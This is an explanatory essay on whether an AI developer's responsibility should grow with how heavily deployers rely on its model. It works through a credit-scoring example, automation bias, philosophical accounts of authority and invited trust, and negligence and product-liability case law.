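# Should an AI developer's responsibility grow with how heavily deployers rely on its model?

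## What does it mean for responsibility to follow reliance?

Many organisations now use AI models built by other organisations to help make decisions about people. When such a decision goes wrong, someone has to divide responsibility between the developer that built the model and the deployer that used it. One approach, found in several laws and ethical theories, ties the developer's share to reliance: the more closely the deployer's decision follows the model's output, the more responsible the developer should be for the result. A reliance rule is any rule under which a developer's duties begin or grow with deployers' reliance on its model.

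Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring tool that gives each application a score from 0 to 100 and marks anything under 50 as a likely default. A loan officer opens the file, sees the score and signs the decision. The lender neither grants nor refuses a loan without her signature. One applicant has a steady income and has never missed a payment, but a fault in the tool counts a loan he repaid years ago as unpaid, so he scores 38 instead of 71. The officer signs the refusal, even though a bank letter in the file shows that he repaid the loan.

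The company that built the tool is the developer, meaning the organisation that builds a model or AI tool and supplies it to others. The lender is the deployer, which uses the tool in its own decisions. The officer is the reviewer, the person at the deployer who sees the output and can accept or change it. Laws use other names for the developer, such as "vendor" or, in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, "provider".

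Something close to this happened in 2022, when Equifax, one of the largest American credit-reporting companies, changed the code on a scoring server. For about three weeks, some of its models used a fixed date instead of the current one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, later took action. According to its *Consent Order* (2025), which Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings, the company had concluded that over 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low. Thousands of them may have got worse loan terms, but only if lenders acted on the incorrect scores.

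### Reliance, use, trust and agreement

Reliance is the extent to which the output determines the deployer's decision. One way to think about it is to imagine changing only the score in an applicant's file and ask whether the decision changes. If refusals turn into approvals whenever the score crosses 50, the lender relies on the tool almost completely, no matter who signs the decision. If the officer would have refused this applicant at both 38 and 71, the score did not affect the decision.

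Reliance requires more than use. A lender would hardly be relying on the score if it printed it on every file but let its officers decide based on income and payment history.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The two often occur together, but a person may have to rely on a system she does not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A loan officer with three hundred files to clear in a day may think poorly of the score and follow it anyway. If she rejects an applicant because of the score, he loses his loan whether or not she trusts it, so there is more reason to base a rule about responsibility on what she does than on how she feels about the tool.

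Agreement is harder to separate from reliance, because from outside they look the same. An officer who would have refused an applicant anyway agrees with a low score without depending on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by counting only the cases in which the person and the AI differ. They define the level of reliance as

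γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

where a is the final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation and y_H is the person's own view before seeing it. Suppose the officer forms a view on 100 files, and the tool's recommendation matches her view on 90. If she gives way on eight of the other ten, her final decisions match the tool 98 times and her reliance is 80%. If she gives way on only one, they still match 91 times, but her reliance is 10%. A lender that keeps no record of its officers' first opinions cannot compute this figure directly, which is one reason reliance is hard to measure.

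The formula also assumes that the officer has a view of her own. Guo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and find it difficult to conceive of reliance without it. But the assumption is too narrow for questions of responsibility, because an officer who sees the score first and never forms an opinion is, if anything, relying more heavily than one who forms an opinion and abandons it. The broader definition of reliance, as the extent to which the output determines the decision, covers both cases.

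### Actual, intended and foreseeable reliance

A rule also has to specify which kind of reliance counts. Actual reliance is how much deployers follow the model's output. Intended reliance is how much the developer means them to follow it, and foreseeable reliance is how much the developer should expect them to.

These can all differ in the lender's case. Suppose the manual describes the score as one factor among several and tells officers to check it against the applicant's documents. On that evidence, the developer intends moderate reliance. But its sales team promised that an officer could clear a file in ninety seconds, and the screen fills in a reason for refusal whenever the score falls below 50. A developer that designed such a screen should expect officers to follow the score nearly every time. Actual reliance varies even within this one customer. Officers at the main branch almost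 never depart from the score, while a veteran at a small branch overrules it on every third file.

Two of these ideas have rough counterparts in the AI Act, though the Act's versions concern how people use a system more than how much they defer to it. In the European Commission's published definitions, "intended purpose" includes what the provider specifies in its sales materials as well as its instructions, so the ninety-second promise would count as evidence of intention alongside the cautious manual. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour.

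A lender may also rely on a tool less than the developer intended, as when the developer sells it for full automation but the lender's officers ignore it. Or a year after the purchase, the lender may halve its staff and stop attaching bank letters to the files without telling the developer, and so rely on the tool more than the developer could have expected.

Each version of the rule therefore has a weakness. If the rule used actual reliance, the lender's staffing cuts would raise the developer's responsibility. If it used intended reliance, and the manual were the main evidence of it, the developer could lower its responsibility by rewriting the manual. Using foreseeable reliance avoids both problems, but someone has to judge, usually after the harm, what the developer should have foreseen.

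### Automation bias and nominal review

A developer can foresee automation bias, the human tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily or to miss what the system fails to flag. The officer who signs a refusal with the bank letter in front of her may be following the tool too readily. If the tool had scored a heavily indebted applicant at 80 and she had not looked for the debts, she would have missed what it failed to flag. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name and describes it as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

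Automation bias is older than current AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it has long been documented in aviation and report that psychologists understand it mainly as a matter of attention. Of the causes they list, the developer controls the interface, the way it presents information, and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment. The reviewer's own tiredness or conscientiousness also matters. So a high rate of deference does not by itself show who caused it. In the lender's case, the developer built in the pre-filled refusal, and the lender set the workload of three hundred files a day.

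Heavy reliance is also not the same as bias. If the score predicts default better than the officer does, she should follow it in most disagreements. Guo and colleagues call it over-reliance only when a person follows the AI more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. A reliance rule, as defined above, doesn't distinguish over-reliance from justified reliance, so it gives the developer of an excellent tool that customers rightly follow more responsibility than the developer of a poor one that everybody ignores. That result may be defensible, but it needs an argument.

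Nominal review is human review that exists on paper but hardly ever changes a decision that should be changed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes this as a merely formal human role, in which the person rubber-stamps what is otherwise an automated output. A low override rate alone doesn't make review nominal, because an officer who overrules one score in 500 may be doing her job well if only one in 500 was wrong.

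The opposite of reliance is meaningful review by someone with the authority, information, time and willingness to reach a different decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, counts oversight as effective if it makes harms rarer and less severe.

Review can become nominal even when the reviewer is unbiased. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every decision one by one turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. The officer in the lender's case has the authority to approve the loan and has the letter that would justify approval, but at ninety seconds a file, she may not have had time to read the letter.

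### Blame, duties and liability

Responsibility, like reliance, can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) and *What's my role?* (2024) both classify its meanings using a taxonomy from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and three of those meanings matter for a reliance rule.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists conditions that philosophers have thought necessary for it: the party must be a moral agent, have helped cause the outcome, have had the relevant knowledge, have acted freely and have done something wrong. For developers, causation and knowledge are the hardest conditions to establish. For example, the maker of the scoring tool did not itself refuse the loan and had never heard of the applicant.

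Regulatory duties come with a role, such as the duty to test a product or document its limits, and a party owes them in advance, whether or not anyone is later harmed. The CFPB found that Equifax had breached a duty to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. That duty applies whenever a credit reporting company prepares a report on someone, regardless of how the lender treats the report.

Liability, in the sense used here, is the obligation to pay afterwards for a loss.

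Blame, breach of duty and legal liability do not always coincide. A developer might test its tool thoroughly, deserve no blame and breach no duty, but still have to pay compensation under strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. Another might deserve blame for skipping its tests but owe no compensation because the tool happened to be sound. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns of strategies that would shield a developer from legal liability while being morally risky. For example, a developer might sell a product on the promise of ninety-second decisions but include a line in the manual telling officers to verify every score.

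The kind of responsibility also limits which form of reliance a rule can use. A court deciding on compensation can look back at what the officer did with this file. A duty to test before sale applies before anyone has relied on the product being sold, so it has to rest on the reliance the developer intends or should expect, perhaps informed by what earlier customers did. Blame also depends largely on what the developer knew or should have known.

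### Threshold or degree, transfer or addition

Anyone writing a reliance rule then has two choices to make about its shape.

The rule may set a threshold, so that the developer's extra responsibility begins only once reliance passes some point. The EU's highest court took this approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Or responsibility may increase gradually with reliance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reasons this way in arguing that developers should bear more liability as models grow more autonomous and their operators become less able to prevent harm. A threshold is easier to state, but it treats two lenders on either side of the line very differently even when their officers behave almost alike. A gradual rule avoids this but needs a reasonably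 fine measure of reliance.

Responsibility could shift from the deployer to the developer, or the two could share it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* reports a proposal to shift liability to developers such as Tesla because they can better absorb or spread the costs. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) instead recommends joint liability of developer and deployer for systems that keep changing with their users' data.

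How much this choice matters depends on the kind of responsibility at stake. Compensation is a fixed sum, so if the refused applicant lost $5,000, every dollar the developer pays reduces what the lender has to pay. Blame is not divided this way, since an officer who ignored the bank letter is no less careless because the developer was careless too. Duties can also accumulate, since the developer's duty to test the tool does not reduce the lender's duty to train its staff. The idea of responsibility "shifting" to developers therefore fits compensation best and fits blame and duties rather badly.

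*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no single party in the supply chain fully understands how the whole system works, so a rule that places the full burden on one party makes it liable for things it doesn't know about and can't control. The lender cannot see the fault in the code, and the developer may not know about the three hundred files. This is a practical reason not to transfer all responsibility to either party, but it is not a reason against transferring some of it.

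A single law can combine these designs. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer can be liable for a discriminatory decision only if its tool "materially influenced" that decision. Past that threshold, the law divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share of the blame, known as relative fault, and the deployer still answers for its own acts. Relative fault is a matter of degree, but it does not depend only on reliance. An officer's deference to the tool might raise the developer's share, and so might careless testing.

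## Why should a developer answer for someone else's decision to defer?

The lender refused the loan, and its officer signed the refusal. People ordinarily answer for their own decisions, so anyone who thinks the developer is responsible too, and more so the more closely the officer follows the score, has to explain why. The best explanations draw on work about authority, trust and control, much of which philosophers wrote without AI in mind.

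### Authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority's instruction takes the place of some of a person's other reasons, rather than simply being weighed against them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Raz thought such a "pre-emptive" reason combined a reason to do whatever the authority directs with a reason not to act on certain competing considerations. For example, an employee whose manager assigns her a task may still believe that another task would be more efficient, but she doesn't act on that belief.

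Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief. Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, that on this view an authority's belief replaces my own reasons for and against a claim rather than adding to them. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe that instead. I may defer in this way if I conscientiously judge that I will do better by adopting the authority's belief than by working the matter out myself. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS as authorities in this sense, so a credit score could presumably be one too.

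An argument for the developer's responsibility would then run as follows:

1. When the officer defers, the score replaces her own reasons for thinking that an applicant will or won't repay.
2. Whoever supplies the reasons for a decision shares responsibility for it.
3. The developer supplied the score.
4. So the developer shares responsibility for the refusal, and has more of it the more of her reasons the score replaced.

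Premise 1 fits the definition of reliance and helps explain why a sensible officer might defer. Suppose the tool predicts correctly for 90 applicants in 100 and the officer for 80, and they disagree about 20. The tool must then be right about 15 of those 20 and the officer about five. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she still gets 80 right. If she tosses a coin each time they disagree, she gets about 85 right. She can beat the tool's 90 only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes Raz making a similar point about expert advice, that a person who doesn't let the advice pre-empt her own assessment doesn't benefit from it.

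But the refused applicant was one of the five, and the officer could have known it because the bank letter was in his file. Pre-emption can be limited. The manager's instruction may displace the employee's views about efficiency without displacing her knowledge that the task is dangerous. Likewise, the score may reasonably displace the officer's hunches about who repays, but not a document showing that the score rests on a mistake. So the officer was wrong to ignore the letter, even if she was right to defer to the score about risk in general.

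Some philosophers think she should not set aside even the hunches. Jennifer Lackey holds that an expert's opinion is evidence to weigh with the rest. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that Zagzebski's rule gives problematic results. This dispute matters more to the officer's responsibility than to the developer's, because Premise 1 requires only that the score did replace her reasons, whether or not it should have.

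Premise 2 is much weaker. McMyler argues that treating something as pre-emptive doesn't make it an authority. Someone who copies his neighbour's gardening methods may trust her judgment over his own, but she hasn't told him to do anything. It would be odd to hold her responsible if his roses died. McMyler also argues that a driver who lets a GPS device settle her route is not ceding responsibility to it, since only agents can take on responsibility. McMyler allows in a footnote that an instrument might have an authority derived from that of its designers, which is roughly what the argument needs, but doesn't develop the idea.

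Darwall (2011) raises a related objection to Raz in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*. He argues that the fact that I would do better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason to think she has authority over me. If he is right, the accuracy of the score cannot by itself make the developer answerable for what the lender does with it.

The argument from authority therefore works only if the developer did something closer to telling the lender what to do. A score of 38 is a prediction, and the lender decided to refuse people who were likely to default. The screen that fills in a reason for refusal is closer to an instruction. If a university group published a model for predicting default as research and a lender downloaded it without asking, the model's scores might replace the officers' reasons just as completely, but the group would be in much the same position as the neighbour.

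### Invited trust

Unlike the neighbour, the developer's sales team asked someone to depend on the model. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that a speaker who tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this is what gives the listener a reason to believe it. A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. If I walk to the fridge, obviously wanting a beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it, but if I tell you there is, I also give you a right to complain if there isn't. Hinchman (2005) argues similarly in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that a speaker who merely influences the evidence leaves her hearer responsible for what he believes, whereas one who invites his trust takes on part of that responsibility.

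Applied to the developer, the argument is:

1. Whoever invites others to rely on their word takes on part of the responsibility for what those others come to believe.
2. The developer invited the lender to rely on its scores.
3. Anyone who takes on such responsibility owes care to the people whom the reliance could foreseeably harm.
4. So the developer owed the applicant care, and the heavier the reliance it invited, the more care it owed.

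For premise 2 to hold, the invitation has to come from the developer, because a score can't invite anyone to do anything. Through its manual and its sales team, the developer told the lender that the scores reflect applicants' credit records and are good enough to clear a file in ninety seconds, though it never told the lender anything about this applicant.

The developer's assurance is about a method, so it can be true even when a refused applicant would have repaid. If three in ten applicants who score 38 default, for example, the other seven repay. But in the lender's case the tool counted a repaid loan as unpaid, so the score did not reflect the applicant's record, and the assurance was false.

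The developer could answer that its manual described the score as only one factor. Hinchman accepts that a speaker can avoid being accountable for telling someone something by conveying it indirectly, and the Notre Dame reviewer thinks that a hedged assurance is impossible. The reviewer also points out that how often people assure each other in Moran's sense is an empirical question. Some developers may publish their models with so many caveats that they assure nobody of anything. But this developer also promised ninety-second decisions, and an officer can hardly check an applicant's documents in that time. A lender that heard both messages could reasonably take them as an invitation to rely heavily on the score.

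The assurance theories don't support premise 3. For both Moran and Hinchman, the right to complain belongs to the person whom the speaker addressed. Moran thinks that someone who overhears a statement gains the same reason to believe it, but not the same right to complain. The applicant didn't even overhear what the developer told the lender, so on these theories, if the developer broke its word, only the lender has the right to complain.

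*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) helps to fill this gap. It describes a layperson who hasn't done the expert's research, may be unable to do it, and may not even understand why the evidence supports the expert's view. She can consult a second expert about the first, but then she depends on the second. Hardwig concludes that she cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone she acknowledges as an expert. The officer is in roughly this position on how much a missed payment or a short work history should count.

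Hardwig's *Toward an ethics of expertise* traces professionals' special responsibilities largely to the social position that their presumed expertise gives them. A responsibility that comes with a position needn't be owed only to the client. Suppose a surveyor carelessly tells a landowner that a wall is safe, and it falls on a passer-by. She gave her word only to the landowner, so the passer-by can't complain that she broke it. He can complain that she carelessly exposed him to danger. The applicant's complaint against the developer is of this kind, and the invitation matters to it because it made the developer's error likely to reach him. (The law of negligent misrepresentation sets its own limits on who may claim for a careless statement.)

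People also depend on an expert only for some questions. The officer had to trust the developer about how to weigh an unpaid loan, but once she had the letter, she didn't need to trust it about whether this loan was unpaid, because she was better placed to know.

### Control

Another approach is to assign responsibility according to who could have prevented the outcome. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap". The maker cannot predict what such a machine will do and the operator cannot control it, so it seems unfair to blame either for the harm it causes.

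Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven responded in 2018 with two conditions for what they called meaningful human control. The system has to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. At least one person involved in its design or use also has to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. The lender's tool fails the first condition because it counted a repaid loan against the applicant when it should have counted in his favour. It may also fail the second, because the officer doesn't understand the model and the engineers who do may know nothing about the ninety-second files.

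Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, worried more about the wrong person being blamed for a harm than about nobody being blamed. Her term "moral crumple zone" refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator nearest to an accident takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. The officer could easily end up in this position because her signature is on the refusal.

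These ideas suggest a third argument:

1. Responsibility for an outcome should follow the ability to understand and influence it.
2. The more closely the officer follows the score, the more the refusal depends on the developer's choices and the less on hers.
3. So the more closely she follows it, the more responsible the developer is.

Premise 2 confuses influence with control. Reliance shows how far the developer's choices reached the applicant, but not who could have prevented that. An officer with a free afternoon who reads the letter and signs the refusal anyway has relied completely on the score while keeping complete control over the decision. If she follows the score because she has three hundred files to clear, the lender's managers could have reduced her workload. Under the argument from control, the developer is responsible for the fault in the code and for the pre-filled refusal,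 and the lender is responsible for the workload. The argument supports a reliance rule only to the extent that the developer helped cause the reliance.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) doubts that today's systems leave any gap in responsibility. People choose what a model optimises for, what data it learns from and where it operates, so in Hilbert's view the chain of human intention behind an output can weaken but never breaks. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds, though not how any throw will land, and has to answer for the risks that come with those odds. On this view, each party's responsibility depends on how specific its intentions were and on what it could foresee.

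This doesn't fully answer Matthias, since people can intend every step of a process and still be unable to foresee its result. Hilbert accepts that unforeseeability reduces culpability, and if it reduces everyone's culpability far enough, the result looks a lot like a responsibility gap. But the lender's case is very different, because a tool that counts repaid loans as unpaid has an ordinary fault that the developer could have found by testing.

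### The deployer's own choice

The lender freely chose to buy the tool and to let its officers defer to it. One might think that this choice was the main wrong, and that a reliance rule distracts from it.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe how organisations can exploit such a distraction. In agency laundering, a party obscures its own moral responsibility by handing an action to a technology or process, which keeps others from demanding an account. Their cases include algorithmic evaluations of schoolteachers and risk assessments in criminal sentencing. The lender could do the same by telling the applicant that the computer turned him down. If responsibility passed from the lender to the developer as reliance rose, the lender's managers could even reduce their own responsibility by forbidding officers to overrule the score.

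This is a serious objection to shifting responsibility from the lender to the developer, but not to holding both responsible. The lender can be fully responsible for its decision to defer while the developer is responsible for having invited it. One person's free choice doesn't generally excuse someone else who encouraged it. An accountant who carelessly assures a client that a tax scheme is legal can't defend herself by saying that the client chose to use it. The lender also relied on what the developer told it when it gave officers ninety seconds per file, partly because the developer's sales team said that would be enough.

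The objection is much stronger once the lender relies on the model more than the developer invited it to. If the lender later cuts staff and its officers defer more as a result, the lender is mostly responsible for the increase, and the developer should not have to answer for it unless the developer had reason to expect it.

Developers can also obscure their own part in a decision. A developer might state in its manual that a human makes every final decision, then design a screen that lets a loan officer agree with the model in one click but requires a page of explanation to disagree. The developer would be using the officer to avoid responsibility, much as the lender uses the score.

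### Conduct the developer cannot see

Suppose two developers sell identical tools with identical manuals and sales promises. One developer's customer gives its officers an hour for each file, and the other's gives them ninety seconds. It seems unfair for the second developer to bear more responsibility when it did nothing different and couldn't see what its customer was doing.

If the rule counts only reliance that a developer invited or should have foreseen, the developer with the hurried customer need not owe more than the other. Unless one of them had reason to expect that customer, both owed the same care in advance and should have designed for the range of customers they could expect. They didn't need to predict the particular case. Hilbert asks whether the harm belongs to a category that was a foreseeable risk of the system. A developer can foresee that some hurried officers will accept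 a pre-filled refusal, even if it doesn't know which ones will, especially if there is good evidence of how reviewers behave.

Luck still plays some part, because the second developer is more likely to have to pay compensation. It also plays a part when two drivers are equally careless but only one of them hits somebody.

A developer also has some control over how much it can see. It could ask its customers how often their officers overrule the score, or require them by contract to report it. If the rule counted only what a developer actually knew, the safest policy would be never to ask. "Should have foreseen" therefore has to include what a reasonable enquiry would have revealed. Making that enquiry may be fairly easy for a company with twenty banks as customers but unrealistic for one whose model thousands of strangers have downloaded.

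### More for one without less for another

Blame, unlike compensation, is not a fixed sum to be divided, which weakens any argument for the developer's responsibility that starts from how little the officer did. If she signs whatever appears on the screen without checking it, the developer is no more careless than before, so its responsibility has to come from something it did itself.

Some responsibility can still pass from the hearer to the speaker. Hinchman describes the speaker as taking on part of the hearer's responsibility for a belief, and McMyler describes the hearer as ceding part of it. So if the applicant asks the officer why she thought that people with an unpaid loan tend to default, she can fairly refer him to the developer. She can't do that if he asks why she didn't read his letter, though she might refer him to her managers, who gave her only ninety seconds.

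Even for compensation, the applicant doesn't always have to collect a fixed share from each party. Hilbert favours liability in proportion to each party's responsibility. Where nobody can separate the parties' contributions, Hilbert favours joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the whole loss from any of them. Suppose the applicant lost $5,000, a court holds the developer 60% responsible, and the lender has gone bankrupt. Under proportional liability, he gets $3,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, he gets all $5,000 from the developer, which then has to try to recover the other $2,000 from the lender.

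Reliance most clearly increases the care that the developer owes beforehand. A manufacturer should test an aircraft bolt more thoroughly than a bookshelf bolt, and this extra testing doesn't reduce the care owed by the mechanic who fits the bolt. For the same reason, the developer of an excellent tool that every lender rightly follows can have more responsibility than the developer of a poor one that everybody ignores. Many more people's loans depend on the excellent tool, so its developer has to test it more thoroughly and correct its faults faster. A developer that does so has met the heavier duty and deserves no blame for the errors that remain.

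## When does the law of negligence and defective products make a supplier answer for reliance?

Suppose the refused applicant sues the developer for the $5,000 he lost by having to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. His moral complaint is fair, but he also needs a legal basis. The two main candidates are negligence, which compensates people for harm caused by someone's carelessness, and product liability, which can make a supplier pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves carelessness. In both, reliance can help either the claimant or the supplier.

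### Negligent misrepresentation

Negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who acts on it, is the part of negligence law most directly concerned with reliance. American courts usually start from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under section 552, a claimant has to show that:

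1. the defendant supplied false information in the course of its business, or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest;
2. it supplied the information to guide others in their business transactions;
3. it did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information;
4. the claimant justifiably relied on the information;
5. the claimant lost money as a result.

The section also requires the claimant to belong to a limited group whom the supplier means to guide, or whom it knows its customer means to guide. The loss must come from a transaction that the supplier meant the information to influence, or knew it would, or from a substantially similar one.

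The lender could probably meet these conditions. Suppose the developer's carelessness causes the tool to give a heavily indebted applicant a score of 80, the lender lends her $20,000, and she defaults. The developer sold its scores to guide this kind of decision. If the lender had instead used the scores to choose new employees, its claim would probably fail, because hiring is too different from lending.

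The recipient's reliance must also be justifiable, so it can't recover if it knew that the information was false or ignored an obvious sign that it was. Under the Restatement, a recipient who was careless in relying recovers nothing, although many states now reduce the damages instead. The lender therefore has to prove that it relied on the score, but if its officer never opened a bank statement in the file that listed the applicant's debts, the developer will argue that the lender relied on the score too much.

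English law reached a similar position through two decisions of the House of Lords. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked about the finances of a client, and the client's bank carelessly replied that the company was good for its ordinary business. The agency lost more than £17,000 when the client failed. The judges accepted that careless words could make a speaker liable for a purely financial loss if the speaker had assumed responsibility towards the person relying on them. (The agency still lost, because the bank had given its reply "without responsibility".)

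*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) set limits on liability for reliance. Caparo bought shares in a company, and eventually the whole company, after reading audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when there had been a loss. The auditors could easily have foreseen that investors would read the accounts, but the judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty. The law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company's managers, but Caparo had used it to decide what to buy. Lord Oliver thought that an adviser would normally owe a duty only if it knew the purpose of the advice, who would receive it, and that the recipient was likely to act on it without independent inquiry.

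Lord Oliver's last condition is close to a reliance rule. A promise that officers can clear a file in ninety seconds is good evidence that the developer knew they would make no inquiries of their own. But under *Caparo*, foreseeable reliance isn't enough when the loss is purely financial. A few American courts have allowed claims by anyone who might foreseeably rely on an audit, but most have worried that such a rule could let a single careless statement bankrupt its author.

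### When the injured person relied on nothing

In these cases the person who relied was also the person who lost money. Section 552 gives the refused applicant no claim, because the lender relied on the score while the applicant bore the loss.

When the harm is physical, American law can hold a supplier of careless information liable to someone who never relied on it. Section 311 of the Restatement covers careless information that leads one person to act in a way that injures another. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), several school districts had written glowing references for an administrator despite past complaints of sexual misconduct. Another district hired him, and a 13-year-old pupil said he then assaulted her. The Supreme Court of California held that she could sue the districts that wrote the references, even though she had never read them, because her school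 had relied on them.

Liability is harder to establish for financial harm. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that American courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, partly because such losses spread so widely that liability might be unlimited. A minority of courts make exceptions when they can find a way to limit who can claim.

The closest English case in the applicant's favour is *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994). An insurance company wrote a careless and damaging reference for a former salesman, and another firm refused to take him on. The House of Lords held that the company owed him a duty of care, although it was the other firm that had relied on the reference. A credit score is a lot like a reference, since a third party reads it and the person it describes suffers if it is wrong.

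Unlike the salesman, who had worked for the company, the applicant has never dealt with the developer. In *Smeaton v Equifax* (2013), a man's credit file still showed a bankruptcy order that a court had rescinded, and he blamed the file for a failed loan application. The English Court of Appeal held that the credit agency owed him no duty of care in negligence. The judges were concerned about liability to an enormous class of people, and they thought data-protection legislation already dealt with the problem. So an English court would probably reject the refused applicant's negligence claim and leave any remedy to statute.

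### Charts and mushrooms

Product liability has the advantage that the victim doesn't need to have relied on anything, or even seen the product. If a car's brakes fail, a pedestrian can sue the manufacturer. But product liability may be hard to apply to a score, because a score is information and courts have disagreed about when information counts as a product.

The cases most favourable to claimants concern Jeppesen, a company that turned official flight data into charts for pilots. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a pilot crashed in West Virginia after using a chart that wrongly showed a full instrument landing system. A federal appeals court treated the chart as a product, mainly because Jeppesen mass-produced its charts and sold them to people who would fly by them. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), another court held Jeppesen liable even though its chart accurately reproduced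 a dangerous government landing procedure. A developer that trains its model on somebody else's faulty records might be similarly liable.

*Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) bears most directly on reliance. Every number on Jeppesen's chart was correct, but its two drawings of the approach to Las Vegas were at different scales, and the chart didn't make this obvious. The appeals court accepted that the chart was defective. Pilots bought Jeppesen's charts because they could take in a drawing at a glance, so Jeppesen couldn't excuse a misleading drawing by pointing to the numbers beside it. A developer has much the same problem if its manual is careful but its screen pre-fills refusals.

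The court in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) reached the opposite conclusion. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass.

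The mushroom hunters relied on the book as completely as any pilot relied on a chart, so heavy reliance can't distinguish these cases. The court in *Winter* gave weight to the kind of thing the publisher had sold. A chart is a technical tool that gives a specific answer for a specific task, while a book contains ideas, and the court feared that strict liability would discourage people from publishing them. It also suggested in passing that software might count as a product if it failed to give the result it was designed to give. On that reasoning, a credit-scoring tool looks more like a chart than a book, but a chatbot that discusses mushrooms is harder to classify.

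Even if the score is a product, the applicant's claim would probably fail, because American product liability, like section 311, mainly covers physical injury and property damage.

### A careless person in between

Suppose instead that the victim has a claim in principle, perhaps because the tool reads medical scans and a patient was physically harmed. The developer will probably argue that a human reviewer should have caught the mistake.

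The first issue is causation. As Choi explains, a negligence claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Software is an obvious cause when a driverless car hits a barrier, but when a person makes the final decision, causation depends on whether that person relied on the output. If a doctor would have sent a patient home whatever an AI tool reported, the developer's carelessness did not cause the harm. A claimant therefore usually wants to prove that the person making the decision followed the output closely.

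A defendant can also escape liability if the link between its conduct and the harm is too remote, as when someone else's unforeseeable act intervenes. Choi considers it uncertain whether a doctor's accidental error while relying on a diagnostic tool would count as such an act. The developer has a better argument if a third party has retrained the model so that it behaves quite differently. Choi finds the argument that the model itself is an intervening actor much less persuasive, because a developer that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls is responsible for releasing it.

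Under ordinary principles, a reviewer's careless deference to a model does not break the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm if the developer should have foreseen that deference. If the developer was careless because tired reviewers would follow a wrong output, it would make little sense to excuse it because a tired reviewer did. In the English case of *Clay v Crump* (1963), for example, an architect agreed to leave a wall standing on a demolition site without checking that it was safe. The demolition contractor and the builder each had a chance to examine the wall, but each assumed that somebody else had dealt with it. It collapsed on a workman. The Court of Appeal rejected the architect's argument that the others' chance to inspect the wall excused him. The architect bore 42% of the damages, the demolition contractor 38% and the builder 20%.

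So careless reliance usually reduces what the developer finally has to pay, but not to zero. Colorado's new law also divides fault between developer and deployer. The result is likely to be different if the reviewer knew that the output was wrong. An officer who reads the bank letter, realises that the score is mistaken and refuses the loan because she dislikes the applicant is using the score as a pretext. It would be harsh to hold the developer liable for her spite, even if it might have foreseen that a reviewer would be inattentive.

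### The learned intermediary

With prescription drugs, the reviewer's judgment can protect the maker completely. The maker normally has a duty to warn about a drug's risks, but under the learned intermediary doctrine it satisfies that duty by warning the doctor. If the warning was adequate and the doctor did not pass it on, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

The doctrine rests on the role of the doctor, who knows the patient's history, weighs the drug's risks against its benefits for that patient and decides whether to prescribe it. The patient can't buy the drug without a prescription. The manufacturer would also struggle to give every patient useful advice about a complicated drug.

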